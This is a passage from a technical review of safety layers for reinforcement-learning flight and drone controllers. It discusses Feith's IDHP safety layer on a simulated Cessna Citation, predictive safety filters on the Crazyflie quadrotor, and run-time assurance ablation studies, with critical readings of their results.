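One solution is to use the model only for what safety requires. Alshiekh and colleagues, who work in formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check computer systems), give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The designer knows that at most 2 litres per second can flow in and that the valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The safety layer therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The designer doesn't need to know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the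 learner tries to find out. The safety layer plans ahead for the worst behaviour that its model of the tank allows, although Rastgoftar cites this work as an example of one-step checking.

### Noticing that the model no longer fits

A controller can also check its model during operation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer use a theorem prover to prove which actions are safe under a given model, and derive two monitors from the proof. The controller monitor checks each action before the learner takes it. The model monitor checks whether the result of the last step is one the model allows. As long as it is, the learner may choose only actions proven safe. If it isn't, the proof no longer applies and the learner may choose any action.

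They tested this with Q-learning on a simulated car following another car, using 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, the ordinary learner's policy crashed from 10,492 of those states, while the monitored learner's policy crashed from none. But the monitored policy fell too far behind from 12,375 states and followed properly from only 473. When random shifts in position made the model wrong 5% of the time, the monitored policy crashed from five states.

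If the model fails, an aircraft would need a better response than allowing every action. A model monitor also detects a mismatch only after the step that reveals it, and by then the aircraft may already have left the viable set.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead includes the unknown quantities in the proof. Its safety layers use formulas similar to the one for the stall limit, rather than a table of cells. An expert proves the formula safe for any values within given bounds, and measurements tighten the bounds during operation. In a simulated collision-avoidance task for aircraft, the learner without a safety layer crashed 987 times on average during training, while learners with a fixed or an adaptive layer never crashed. The average return was 6.7 without a safety layer, 4.5 with the fixed layer and 6.6 with the adaptive one.

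This approach suits an aircraft whose dynamics are poorly known at first but don't change. The bounds can only tighten, so if damage halved the control effectiveness in flight, the layer would keep using a bound that was no longer true.

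## A safety layer over an actor-critic controller: simulated Cessna Citation

A safety layer can adapt to damage if it re-estimates its model of the aircraft during flight. Controllers built on an incremental model already do this, so Feith designed a layer that uses the learner's model. The learner failed 3,165 times in 5,400 simulated flights of a Cessna Citation without the layer, and 329 times in 5,400 flights with it. However, because the learner and the layer share a model, one wrong estimate can cause errors in both at the same time.

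### A critic that estimates slopes

The learner uses incremental dual heuristic programming (IDHP), an actor-critic method that needs no offline training. Its critic estimates the gradient of a state's value, written λ, with one entry for each state variable. An entry of 1.25 for pitch rate means that raising the pitch rate by 1° per second would add about 1.25 to the value. An ordinary critic estimates only the value, as a single number, so the actor would have to compare several states to find out which way to move the elevator.

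To use this, the actor also needs the control effectiveness G from the incremental model. After each step, the method changes every weight w in the actor network by

Δw = η (∂r/∂q + γλ) G (∂δ/∂w)

The first bracket is the gain in total reward from a slightly higher pitch rate. Multiplying it by G gives the gain from moving the elevator, and the last factor is the effect of the actor's weight on the elevator deflection. Suppose the pitch rate is 1° per second below the command. With the squared-error reward, ∂r/∂q is 2. If λ is 1.25 and γ is 0.8, the bracket is 3, and with G = −0.3 the product is −0.9. The actor therefore learns to use a more negative deflection in this state, which raises the nose.

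The critic learns by making its estimates consistent from one step to the next, as Q-learning does. The gradient in the old state s should match the gradient in the new state s′, multiplied by how strongly the old state affects the new one:

λ(s) ≈ (∂r/∂s′ + γλ(s′)) (F + G ∂δ/∂s)

The term with G is there because the actor would also have chosen a different deflection at a different pitch rate. If F is 0.9 and the actor adds 1° of elevator for each extra degree per second of pitch rate, the last bracket is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The critic's target for the old state is then 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

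Both updates depend on G. Heyer, Kroezen and van Kampen (2020) note in *Online Adaptive Incremental Reinforcement Learning Flight Control for a CS-25 Class Aircraft* that the estimates need the correct sign and, to some extent, the correct relative size. In their simulation, an IDHP controller learned to follow pitch-rate and roll-rate commands in under 30 seconds. It then flew climbs, descents and turns at four combinations of speed and altitude, 100 times each, without failing.

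IDHP uses only the slopes F and G from the model. It does not need the model to predict where the aircraft will be, because it can measure that one step later. A safety layer must act before that measurement is available, so Feith's layer relies on the same model for the harder task of predicting where the aircraft will be.

### Ten steps ahead, then a fifth of a degree

When the actor proposes a deflection, the layer uses the incremental model to predict the next ten states one at a time, assuming that the actor's command stays the same. Looking more than one step ahead lets the layer handle the angle of attack, which Dalal and colleagues' formula could not. But each prediction after the first starts from the previous one, so errors build up.

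The layer then checks the result against the aircraft's limits on load factor, pitch rate, angle of attack, speed and altitude, in that order. Feith took the order from research on recovering aircraft from upsets. It matters when two limits conflict. In Feith's example, the aircraft is below its minimum altitude and the controller proposes an extreme pull-up. The layer predicts that this would exceed the load factor limit, which it handles first, so it softens the pull-up even though the aircraft is too low.

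If the prediction crosses a limit, the layer discards the proposal and moves the elevator by 0.0035 radians, about 0.2°, from its previous position:

δ_executed = δ_previous + d × sign(Gᵢ) × 0.2°

Here Gᵢ is the estimated effect of the elevator on the quantity that is about to cross its limit. The factor d is −1 if that quantity is about to exceed its maximum and +1 if it is about to fall below its minimum. The thesis prints the rule without d, which would push the aircraft the same way at both limits. The results suggest that the program did distinguish between the two limits.

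Suppose the elevator was at −1°, the actor proposes −2°, and the predicted pitch rate exceeds its maximum. G is negative and d is −1, so the executed deflection is −0.8°, slightly more nose-down than the previous −1°.

The projection formula in the previous layer calculated how large a correction was needed. This rule always corrects by 0.2°, which may be too little to prevent the crossing. Feith wanted small corrections because a sudden jump could take the aircraft to states where the actor and critic are no longer accurate. He suggests using the incremental model to adapt the correction size in flight.

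The rule also assumes that G has the same sign over one step as over several. This holds for pitch rate but may not for altitude. Nose-up elevator pushes the tail down, so the aircraft first sinks slightly and climbs only once the wing meets the air at a larger angle. An accurate one-step estimate for altitude could therefore have the opposite sign to the effect that matters a few seconds later. The altitude results below suggest that this did little harm, at least at low learning rates.

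This layer looks only ten steps ahead, so it does not define a forward invariant set. Unlike Feith's earlier layer in the simple altitude task, it does not check whether a crossing has already become unavoidable.

### Training the actor on its corrections

In the altitude task, the table entry for a blocked action never changed, so the learner could go on proposing it indefinitely. Feith's second design fixes this. Whenever the layer intervenes, the actor skips its usual update and instead reduces the loss

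L = 10 (δ_executed − δ_proposed)²

In the example, the actor shifts its output from −2° towards −0.8°. The factor of 10 makes these updates stronger, so the actor quickly learns to imitate the layer.

This training is essential because the layer never acts on two successive steps, so the command after each intervention goes to the elevator unchecked. Feith added this restriction to keep the motion smooth for the critic.

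If the actor learned nothing and kept proposing −2°, the layer would send −0.8° at the first step and let −2° through unchecked at the second. It could act again at the third step, but would send −1.8° because its correction starts from the elevator's previous position. The elevator would then alternate between −2° and −1.8° for as long as the prediction stayed outside the limit. The layer therefore cannot hold off a repeated bad command by itself, and the actor has to stop proposing it.

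Feith's plots of the actor's weights are consistent with this. The weights drift noisily without the layer but move in steps with it, one at each intervention.

### A command that sits on the limit

Feith tested the design on a detailed nonlinear simulation of a Cessna Citation 500, starting at 2,000 metres and 90 metres per second. The actor and critic each had one hidden neuron and received only the pitch rate and the commanded pitch rate. An actor this small is little more than a proportional controller with an adjustable offset, which helps explain how it can learn within seconds.

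In the first experiment, the commanded pitch rate followed a sine wave for one minute, with an amplitude of 5° per second and a period of ten seconds. Feith imposed artificial limits on the pitch rate and narrowed them during each run. Where the sine wave would have exceeded a limit, the command followed the limit instead, so even a slight overshoot counted as a crossing. Feith tested each controller in 100 runs.

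Overall tracking was similar with and without the layer. In the run that Feith examines closely, the unlayered learner overshot the limit and oscillated around it until the command moved away. The layered learner oscillated briefly but stayed within the limit, then settled slightly further from it than commanded. This gap is a small drawback of the imitation training, which taught the actor to avoid the limit even where flying exactly along it would have earned the most reward.

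Feith also compared the layer's predictions with what the aircraft did next. The dangerous error is a false negative, where the layer fails to predict that the aircraft will cross a limit. Feith argues that none occurred, because the predicted value was generally above the measured value when the measured value was rising and below it when it was falling. This is a weak test, since it shows only that the layer predicted the direction of change correctly. With a limit of 10° per second, a layer that predicts the pitch rate will rise from 9° to 9.8° per second would pass the test even if the pitch rate went on to reach 10.5° per second.

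### The height task

The second experiment is the largest. The aircraft had to follow an altitude profile for about five minutes without crossing any of these limits:

| Quantity, in order of priority | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | −0.5 | 3 |
| Pitch rate | −15°/s | 20°/s |
| Angle of attack | −5° | 12° |
| Speed | 80 m/s | 130 m/s |
| Altitude | 1,800 m | 2,600 m |

Learning to control altitude directly was too difficult, so two conventional PID controllers converted the altitude command into a pitch-rate command, and the learner only had to follow that command.

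Learning controllers often work only with carefully chosen settings, and Feith tested whether the safety layer would make that choice less critical. Each controller flew 100 runs with each of the 54 combinations of six learning rates, three learning rates for the networks' offsets, and three sizes of random starting weights. The critic's learning rate was always twice the actor's.

| Actor learning rate | Failures without the layer | Failures with the layer | Runs per controller |
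|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 894 | 1 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 887 | 2 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 597 | 0 | 900 |
| 1 | 39 | 1 | 900 |
| 2 | 361 | 98 | 900 |
| 5 | 387 | 227 | 900 |
| Total | 3,165 | 329 | 5,400 |

At the three lowest learning rates, the layer cut failures from 2,378 to 3 in 2,700 runs. The aircraft started out of trim, so it drifted away from level flight during learning, and a slow learner did not gain control in time. The layer made many small corrections during this period, and each one also trained the actor. The layer probably helped as much by speeding up a slow learner as by blocking dangerous commands.

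However, a controller could survive and still fly poorly. Feith capped the score for poor tracking at −75, and at low learning rates neither controller scored better than that.

The comparison at a learning rate of 1 is more useful to an engineer, because the learner without the layer worked best at that rate. The layer reduced failures there from 39 to 1 in 900, or from about 4% to 0.1%. This is a clear improvement, but the overall totals overstate the layer's value for a well-tuned controller, since most of the 3,165 failures come from settings nobody would choose for flight. Feith would reply that an aircraft faces many different tasks, and the best setting for one may be poor for another.

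### Where the layer made things worse

At learning rates of 2 and 5, most failures instead occurred because the updates grew without bound until the actor commanded an infinite elevator deflection and the simulation broke down. The layer reduced these failures overall, but it made them more common with the largest starting weights, where the learner without the layer usually learned quickly at high rates.

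Feith's explanation is that the layer slowed the learning. Another possibility is that the imitation updates made the instability worse, since the factor of 10 comes on top of a learning rate that is already too high. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

Heyer and colleagues addressed this kind of failure within the learner. They added a *target critic*, a copy of the critic that moves only 1% of the way towards the original at each step, and used it to calculate the critic's targets. These targets therefore change more slowly than the critic's own estimates. In 500 training runs from an untrimmed start, using the highest pair of learning rates from Feith's experiment, 5.2% failed without the target critic and none failed with it. The target critic also slowed learning, with most runs settling about 20 seconds later.

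The two sets of failure rates are not directly comparable. Heyer and colleagues counted only numerical breakdowns during a one-minute task, and their networks had ten hidden neurons. Their actor's output function also kept commands within the elevator's physical limits, whereas Feith's actor could command any deflection. Still, their result suggests that stabilising an unstable learner directly is better than leaving a safety layer to correct its output.

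### Better tracking among the survivors

At the lower learning rates where the learner without the safety layer could finish, its successful runs scored about 15% better than those of the learner with the layer. At higher rates, the difference was negligible. Feith attributes the advantage to freer exploration.

This comparison is skewed, though, because it leaves out failed runs. At a learning rate of 0.5, only 303 of the 900 unlayered runs finished, probably those with favourable starting weights. All 900 layered runs finished, including many that would have failed without the layer. Some or all of the 15% difference could therefore come from the unlayered runs' better starting weights. Comparing only pairs of runs that had the same starting weights and both finished would show how much the layer itself worsened tracking.

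### Half an elevator

In the third experiment, both controllers again followed a pitch-rate command, this time starting from trimmed flight and with fixed limits. After 56 seconds, Feith halved the elevator's effectiveness and put the aircraft out of trim. The nose dropped, and the controllers had to hold about 3° of nose-up elevator and make larger elevator movements around that position.

Both aircraft recovered. The safety layer intervened almost immediately and continued to do so for longer than in the first experiment. Its corrections moved the actor's weights in the same direction as ordinary learning, but faster, and the aircraft with the layer stayed closer to the command. Feith does not report the number of limit crossings for this experiment.

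The result is encouraging because the learned model was probably out of date. Feith used a forgetting factor of 1, so the model gave old measurements as much weight as new ones. Ten seconds after the failure, about 85% of its data still came from the undamaged aircraft. But the failure halved the elevator's effect without changing its direction, and the correction rule depends only on the direction. Each 0.2° correction was half as effective as before.

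Heyer and colleagues also used a forgetting factor of 1 and reset the model's uncertainty to its starting value whenever the prediction error jumped. When they halved the effect of the ailerons in simulation, the model's estimate of the ailerons' effect on roll correctly fell from 0.24 to 0.12.

### Does the layer slow learning?

Feith claims in the summary of the work that the layer does not slow learning. The third experiment does not show whether this is true. Both controllers learned to follow the command in about 30 seconds, but in the run whose weights Feith plots, the layer did not act until the elevator failed, so the two controllers were the same until then.

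The other results are mixed. The layer sped up learning at low learning rates and after the elevator failure, but Feith reports that it slowed learning at high rates. In the first experiment, where the layer acted regularly, tracking was similar with and without it. Feith did not measure how learning time varied with how often the layer intervened, which would be needed to support the claim. The results suggest that the layer interfered little with learning at moderate learning rates, when the aircraft spent most of its time away from the limits.

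### When the learner and the layer share a mistake

All these simulations used perfect measurements, without noise or delay, and covered only pitch motion, with the ailerons and rudder unused. Feith recommends adding noise, mainly to find out how it affects the layer's predictions. There is reason to expect trouble, because in the Citation flights a different learning controller with the same type of incremental model twice estimated the elevator's effect with the wrong sign.

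Neither those flights nor Feith's simulations tested a safety layer with a wrong sign, so the following is an inference from the flights. In the example used for the projection formula, the pitch rate is steady at 9° per second, with a limit of 10° and a command of 7°. Here the elevator's true effect is −2, but the model's estimate is +2.

| Elevator movement | Predicted pitch rate | True pitch rate | What the layer does |
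|---|---|---|---|
| −1° | 7°/s | 11°/s | Allows it |
| +1° | 11°/s | 7°/s | Replaces it with −0.2°, which gives 9.4°/s |

The projection formula would produce the same error. An independent learner might seldom propose the dangerous command, so the outcome would depend on luck. Here the learner uses the same estimate as the layer. Multiplying the required decrease in pitch rate by the wrongly positive G trains the actor to move the elevator in the negative direction, which is the command the layer fails to identify as dangerous.

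The layer may also fail to react after the crossing. At a pitch rate of 11° per second, the learner needs to lose 4° and proposes another −2° of elevator. The model ignores motion already under way and predicts 7° per second, so the layer lets the command through and the pitch rate rises to 15° per second. When the layer intervenes, as in the second row, it moves the elevator the wrong way and then trains the actor to copy that movement.

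How long this lasts depends on how quickly new data correct the model. Early in a flight, one or two wrong-way movements can be enough to correct it, as in the earlier Citation example. With a forgetting factor of 1, the uncertainty in G shrinks as data accumulate. Once it has fallen to 0.01, a −1° movement lowers the estimate only from +2 to +1.96, and reaching zero would take a hundred such movements. If sensor delays caused the error, new data may not help, because the new measurements would be delayed too.

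Wrong estimates can also occur with perfect sensors. In Heyer and colleagues' simulation, nearly every entry in the model was identified within ten seconds, but the estimated effect of the rudder on roll started out wrong and was corrected only slowly. They think this was partly because they did not deliberately move the rudder. The pitch tests avoid this problem, but a version of Feith's layer that handled all three control surfaces would have to estimate many more such entries correctly.

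One remedy is to give the layer some knowledge that the learner cannot overwrite. Engineers could fix the sign of the elevator's effect in the correction rule, much as Konatala and colleagues suggest penalising estimates with the wrong sign. The layer could also make a second prediction, using a model built before the flight, and intervene if either prediction crossed a limit. The second check would make the layer more conservative, and after damage the fixed model might be wrong about the size of the effect. But in the example, even a fixed model with half the true effect would predict that the −1° movement causes a rise to 10° per second, which is the limit, instead of a fall to 7°.

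### What came after

Later research at Delft has addressed the safety of learning controllers in several ways. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Optimal Flight Control with Output Feedback and Input Constraints*, Sun and van Kampen built limits on control movements into the actor of a closely related method. This prevents commands like the infinite deflections in Feith's failed runs, but a permitted deflection can still stall the aircraft. *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* studies whether such a controller converges, using a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state that should shrink over time. The analysis allows for errors in the incremental model's predictions, which Feith's layer treats as exact.

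Other designs give IDHP a better starting point by combining it with an offline method. Two examples are *Hybrid Soft Actor-Critic and Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming Reinforcement Learning* (Teirlinck and van Kampen, 2024) and *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*. An offline policy can fly the aircraft from the first second, which removes the slow start that caused most of the failures in the height task, but the offline policy does not keep the aircraft within its limits while IDHP adapts online.

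The closest successor to Feith's design comes from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), who work outside Delft. *Incremental Safe Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control with Control Barrier Function* uses the same kind of learner and the same least-squares model, but has no separate safety layer. Instead, it adds a *control barrier function*, which expresses the limits mathematically, to the quantity that the learner minimises. In simulations of pitch motion, the angle of attack stayed within its safe range while the aircraft followed its command. The learner still uses the estimated G to determine which way to move the elevator, so an estimate with the wrong sign could steer the aircraft towards the limit.

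The two models are easier to separate when the learner does not have one. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Gatti, 2023) places a safety layer over deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic method that learns without a model of the aircraft. The layer adjusts the commanded pitch rate according to safe ranges for angle of attack and load factor. In *Constraint Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aeroelastic Aircraft* (2025), a Delft thesis on aircraft with flexible wings, a conventional controller uses detailed models made in advance to calculate safe bounds on the learner's commands during training. The learner's mistakes do not affect such bounds, but damage in flight could make them wrong.

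## What a safety layer costs the learner: small-drone experiments and theory

Feith's simulations left open whether a safety layer slows learning or makes the trained controller fly worse. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested both questions on the Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor. In simulation, learners trained with a safety layer needed fewer steps than learners given one only after training, and the best of them flew slightly better with the layer on. But some learners trained with the layer could hardly fly without it.

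### A plan that ends somewhere safe

The layer in these experiments is a *predictive safety filter*. Each time the learner proposes an action, the layer looks for a plan, which is a sequence of commands for the next H time steps. The plan has to keep the drone within its limits and end in a *terminal set*, where a simple hand-tuned controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely. The layer chooses the qualifying plan whose first command is closest to the proposed action. It executes that command, discards the rest and plans again at the next step.

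Like SHERPA, the layer predicts a set of possible states for each step, and the whole set has to fit within the limits. Once the layer has a plan, it will have a backup at every later step, as long as the model's error stays within its bound. Each new backup consists of the unused commands of the previous plan, followed by one from the terminal controller. SHERPA's backups had to end near a state the vehicle had already visited, but this layer's end in a terminal set that the designer supplies in advance, along with its controller.

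Suppose the drone must stay within 0.95 metres of the centre and can brake at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 0.2 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. It is 0.70 metres out, moving outwards at that speed, and the learner proposes to carry on. One step of 0.04 seconds takes it to 0.74 metres, from where it can still stop at 0.94, so the layer allows the action. If the learner proposes the same again, the drone would reach 0.78 metres and could not stop before 0.98. The layer then substitutes the gentlest braking that still lets the drone stop in time, about 1.85 m/s². (This ignores model error and the time the drone takes to tilt.)

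Sometimes no plan satisfies every limit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore softened the limits, so that a plan may exceed them but incurs a large penalty in the optimisation. The optimisation then always produces a command, but no longer guarantees that the drone stays within them.

### Three changes to training

The learner used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a neural-network policy in small steps using data from the policy's latest version. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested every combination of three changes to its training:

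- **Filtering actions.** The layer checks proposed actions during training as well as afterwards. The learner records the action it proposed together with the reward that the executed action earned, so it treats the layer as part of the drone.
- **Penalising corrections.** The learner loses reward according to the size of each correction: r − w|a_proposed − a_executed|², where w is the penalty weight.
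- **Safe resets.** Each episode starts in a state for which the layer can find a plan. If it finds none, the program draws another starting state.

The simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight about 2 metres wide. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow it exactly. At each of the 250 steps, the drone earned a reward of e^(−2d²), where d is its distance in metres from the moving target, so it earned 1 per step for perfect tracking and about 0.6 for an error of half a metre.

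### What the layer cost in simulation

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained five policies with each set-up and tested them from 100 starting points. The learners with a layer used all three changes. The others used none, but some paid a fixed penalty for each step outside the limits. *Safety Filtering While Training* gives these average results, where "command movement" measures how fast the motor commands changed:

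| Training | Return with layer | Return without layer | Command movement with layer | Training steps outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No layer, penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| No layer, penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No layer, penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Layer, w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
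| Layer, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Layer, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Layer, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The last column shows the clearest benefit. The remaining 0.22% comes from the softened limits, and no policy left the limits in the tests with the layer on. The 82.8% is not a crash rate, though. The figure-eight itself crosses the limits, and nothing discourages a learner without a penalty from crossing them. Episodes also continued after a crossing, because ending them stopped the unprotected learners from converging.

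The gain in final performance is much smaller. The best learner with a layer scored 7% more than the plain learner but only 2% more than the best learner with a fixed penalty. Scores within each set-up had a standard deviation of about 14 points. A designer who can accept violations in a simulator could use a well-chosen penalty to get a controller that performs nearly as well.

Learners with filtered actions and safe resets reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than the plain learner, and passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching a return of 200 probably took about twice as much computing time. The extra computing time isn't worthwhile in a fast simulator, but it can be on an aircraft, where each step costs money and carries risk. The average step took 12 to 15 milliseconds, which fits within the 20 milliseconds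 between commands, whereas SHERPA's search was too slow to fit.

Of the three changes, filtering prevented the most violations, safe resets sped up learning the most, and the correction penalty made the flight smoother. Using all three together gave the highest return. An aircraft learning in flight would lose part of the speed-up from safe resets, because it cannot jump to a convenient starting state after every episode.

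### Taking the layer away, or adding it late

With a weight of 1, removing the layer cut the return from 214 to 31. The earlier example suggests why. When the drone is 0.74 metres out, the layer replaces both "carry on" and "accelerate outwards" with braking at 1.85 m/s². Both proposals then earn the same reward, so without a penalty the reward doesn't favour the milder one. The learner never has to learn to brake because the layer always does it, so the drone accelerates outwards when the layer is removed.

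The correction penalty distinguishes the two proposals because the more extreme one needs a larger correction. At a weight of 10, the average return no longer depended on the layer, although it varied widely between tests (standard deviation 50). The penalty made the policies less dependent on the layer for tracking, but even at a weight of 100 they broke the limits without it, so the layer had to stay on for safety.

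Policies trained without a layer have the opposite problem and can do worse when one is added. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added a layer to the plain learner, its return fell from 222 to 200. Such a policy steers along the path towards the far side of the limit, the layer brakes, the tracking error grows, and the policy pushes outwards again. With this *chattering*, command movement was 16.4, compared with 3.8 for the learner with a layer and a weight of 10.

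The limits themselves also contribute to the 22-point drop, since without the layer the drone could follow the path outside them. Training with the layer recovered 14 of the 22 points, so at least that much of the drop came from having trained the policy without it. Some or all of the other eight points may be unavoidable for any policy that obeys the limits.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) draws the same lesson for robots in competitive games and says that using the same layer in training and deployment is critical. A designer can also use *hedging* to hide the corrections from the learner, as in a learning add-on for a fixed-wing drone.

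### Why a perfect layer would cost nothing in the end

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety layer need not lower the best performance a learner can eventually reach. The proof assumes a *perfect* layer, which changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can stay safe forever.

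A perfect layer leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available to the learner. The layer also turns whatever the learner proposes into safe behaviour, so no policy under the layer can do better than the best safe one. Therefore, if the layer stays on after training, the best achievable return is the same as for a learner that obeys the limits by itself.

The theorem does not cover how long learning takes. It assumes that the dynamics and the layer stay the same over time, so it does not apply if the aircraft is damaged in flight. It also assumes that the layer never forbids a safe action. The Crazyflie's layer does forbid some safe actions, because it leaves a margin for model error and plans only 0.4 seconds ahead. *FAITH* (2026) proves a similar result and cautions that this does not guarantee anything for the deployed controller, whose learned layer is only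 an approximation.

In principle, the penalty on corrections is compatible with this theory. It doesn't change which behaviour is best, because the learner can avoid every penalty by proposing what the layer would have executed anyway. But PPO adds random variation to its actions while it trains, so a policy that flies right along a limit still incurs penalties. This probably explains why the return fell to 202 at a weight of 100.

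### Flights on the real drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then tested the policies on a real Crazyflie. The policies had trained in simulation, with random variations and noise to prepare them for the drone, and did not learn in flight. They commanded roll and pitch angles to fly the figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, with the layer on. The maximum possible return was 375. The researchers flew each set-up five times.

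| Training | Return | Command movement | Training steps outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| No layer, penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Layer, w = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Layer, w = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Layer, w = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Training under the layer improved the return by up to 20% over the plain learner. No controller that trained under the layer beat the penalised learner on both return and command movement. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report up to 1.5% more return for 7% more command movement, but these figures belong to different controllers. The one with the highest return moved its commands 39% more than the penalised learner, and the one with 7% more movement had a 2% lower return.

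The last column also shows how much the layer depends on the accuracy of its model. In the first simulation the model was very accurate, and the learners were outside the limits in about 0.2% of training steps. With noise and random variations, that rose to between 2.7% and 11.9%.

The real drone did not quite match the model either. The largest prediction error was 0.127, but large errors were rare, so the layer allowed only for errors up to 0.052, and its safety argument did not cover the outliers. The engineers also fitted the model to flights that the real Crazyflie had made without the layer, which would not be possible with an aircraft that has just been damaged.

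### The run-time assurance ablation

Five policies per set-up is a small sample when some policies come to depend on the layer and others don't. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 learners, ten for each of 88 set-ups, for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). *Run-time assurance* is the aerospace term for a safety layer, and an *ablation study* removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes.

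The tasks were to balance a pendulum and dock a spacecraft. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to arrive at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Its speed limit falls as it gets closer, much as an aircraft's permitted pitch rate falls as its angle of attack rises towards stall, so lessons about learning near such a boundary may well carry over to aircraft. The failure rates don't carry over, because the simulated spacecraft follows known linear equations without noise, and its thrusters change its speed directly.

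In the results below, the learner used PPO, and the layer handed control to a backup controller whenever the spacecraft was about to become unsafe. An *explicit* layer checks the state against a formula prepared in advance, while an *implicit* layer simulates the backup controller to see whether it would succeed. The percentages show how often docking succeeded.

| Task | Layer | Penalty for interventions | With layer | Without layer |
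|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in 2D | Implicit | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Implicit | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | Implicit | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Implicit | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Docking in 2D | Explicit | No | 85% | 83% |
| Docking in 2D | Explicit | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a safety layer always carries a risk of dependence on it, that penalising interventions reduces this risk, and that which learners become dependent is a matter of chance. On the pendulum, PPO learners whose training recorded the actions they had proposed eventually needed no interventions and balanced equally well without the layer.

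Another set-up recorded the executed action as if the learner had chosen it. When PPO learners were trained this way with the explicit layer, none docked in 2D, whether or not the layer was still on. PPO assumes that its data come from its own policy, which is why Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recorded the proposed action. Q-learning does not make this assumption, so Feith could credit the executed action in the table.

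Hamilton and colleagues rank a learner that trains without a safety layer and is penalised for violations above all those that train with a layer. However, they ranked the learners by performance *without* the layer, and the order can change if the layer stays on. With the explicit layer left on in 2D, the penalised learner that trained under it docked 88% of the time, compared with 67% for the one that trained without it. An aircraft also cannot train by breaking its limits. Where exploration has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend training with the layer and a penalty.

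They also warn that comparisons in this field can be unfair. When they reran published studies from the original code, they found that some had given only the safe learners easier starting states, or had tuned only the safe learners' settings. Almost all the reported improvement disappeared once they corrected for this. The Crazyflie results may have a similar problem, because safe resets keep the learner from starting in states it cannot recover from. Every policy had the same starting points in the tests, so the final returns are comparable, but part of the tenfold speed-up may come from easier starts.

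*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from a safety layer. Its learner chooses both a command and how long to hold it. Without the layer and its penalty, a simulated quadrotor strayed about three times as far by one measure and needed new commands more often. The experiment removed both together, so it cannot show whether the layer, the penalty or both helped.

### A recovery that never hands back control

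The layers described so far return control to the learner as soon as the danger has passed. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied one that doesn't. Their simulated hexarotor, a six-rotor drone, has to fly a route in random wind while staying inside a box of permitted airspace. When the safety layer takes over, it stops the rotors and opens a parachute, which ends the mission.

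Here reinforcement learning trains only the safety layer and does not change the autopilot. At each step the layer either lets the flight continue or deploys the parachute. The penalty is 1 for leaving the box and smaller for deploying the parachute. The designer can raise the parachute penalty to discourage false alarms.

The difficulty comes from exploration, since a learner commonly picks a random action in a small share of steps. If that share is 1% and half the random choices deploy the parachute, the chance of never deploying it over 1,000 steps is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Almost every episode then ends under the parachute, and the learner hardly ever sees a completed mission. In the first experiments, the parachute opened in every episode. Exploring less would help, but it would give the learner too little evidence about when the parachute is needed.

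Lazarus and colleagues solved this with a simple rule that deployed the parachute when the drone came within a fixed distance of the edge. They recorded episodes under this rule, trained the layer on them, and then let it learn from its own decisions. The trained layer offered a better trade-off between false alarms and escapes than the simple rule at any distance they tried. However, it used the drone's velocity and the wind as well as the distance, so some of its advantage may come from the extra information. A hand-written rule that took stopping distance into account might have done as well.

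The same bias can affect a learning flight controller. If a pilot disconnects it whenever the aircraft approaches a limit, the controller gets no data on how to recover from there.

### How much safe learning costs in theory

These experiments measure the cost of particular layers on particular tasks. Control theorists ask how small the cost can be in principle, usually for the *linear quadratic regulator*. In its simplest form, the system has one state x and one control u:

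x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

Here w is a random disturbance, such as a gust. Each step adds a penalty of q x² + r u², so the controller should keep x near zero without using much control. The controller isn't given a or b. The safety constraint requires the expected next state, a x + b u, to stay between two limits.

*Regret* is the learning controller's total cost minus the expected cost of the best controller from a comparison group that knows a and b from the start. The best controller must obey the same limits, so regret leaves out the cost of the limits and measures only what the learning controller loses by having to learn.

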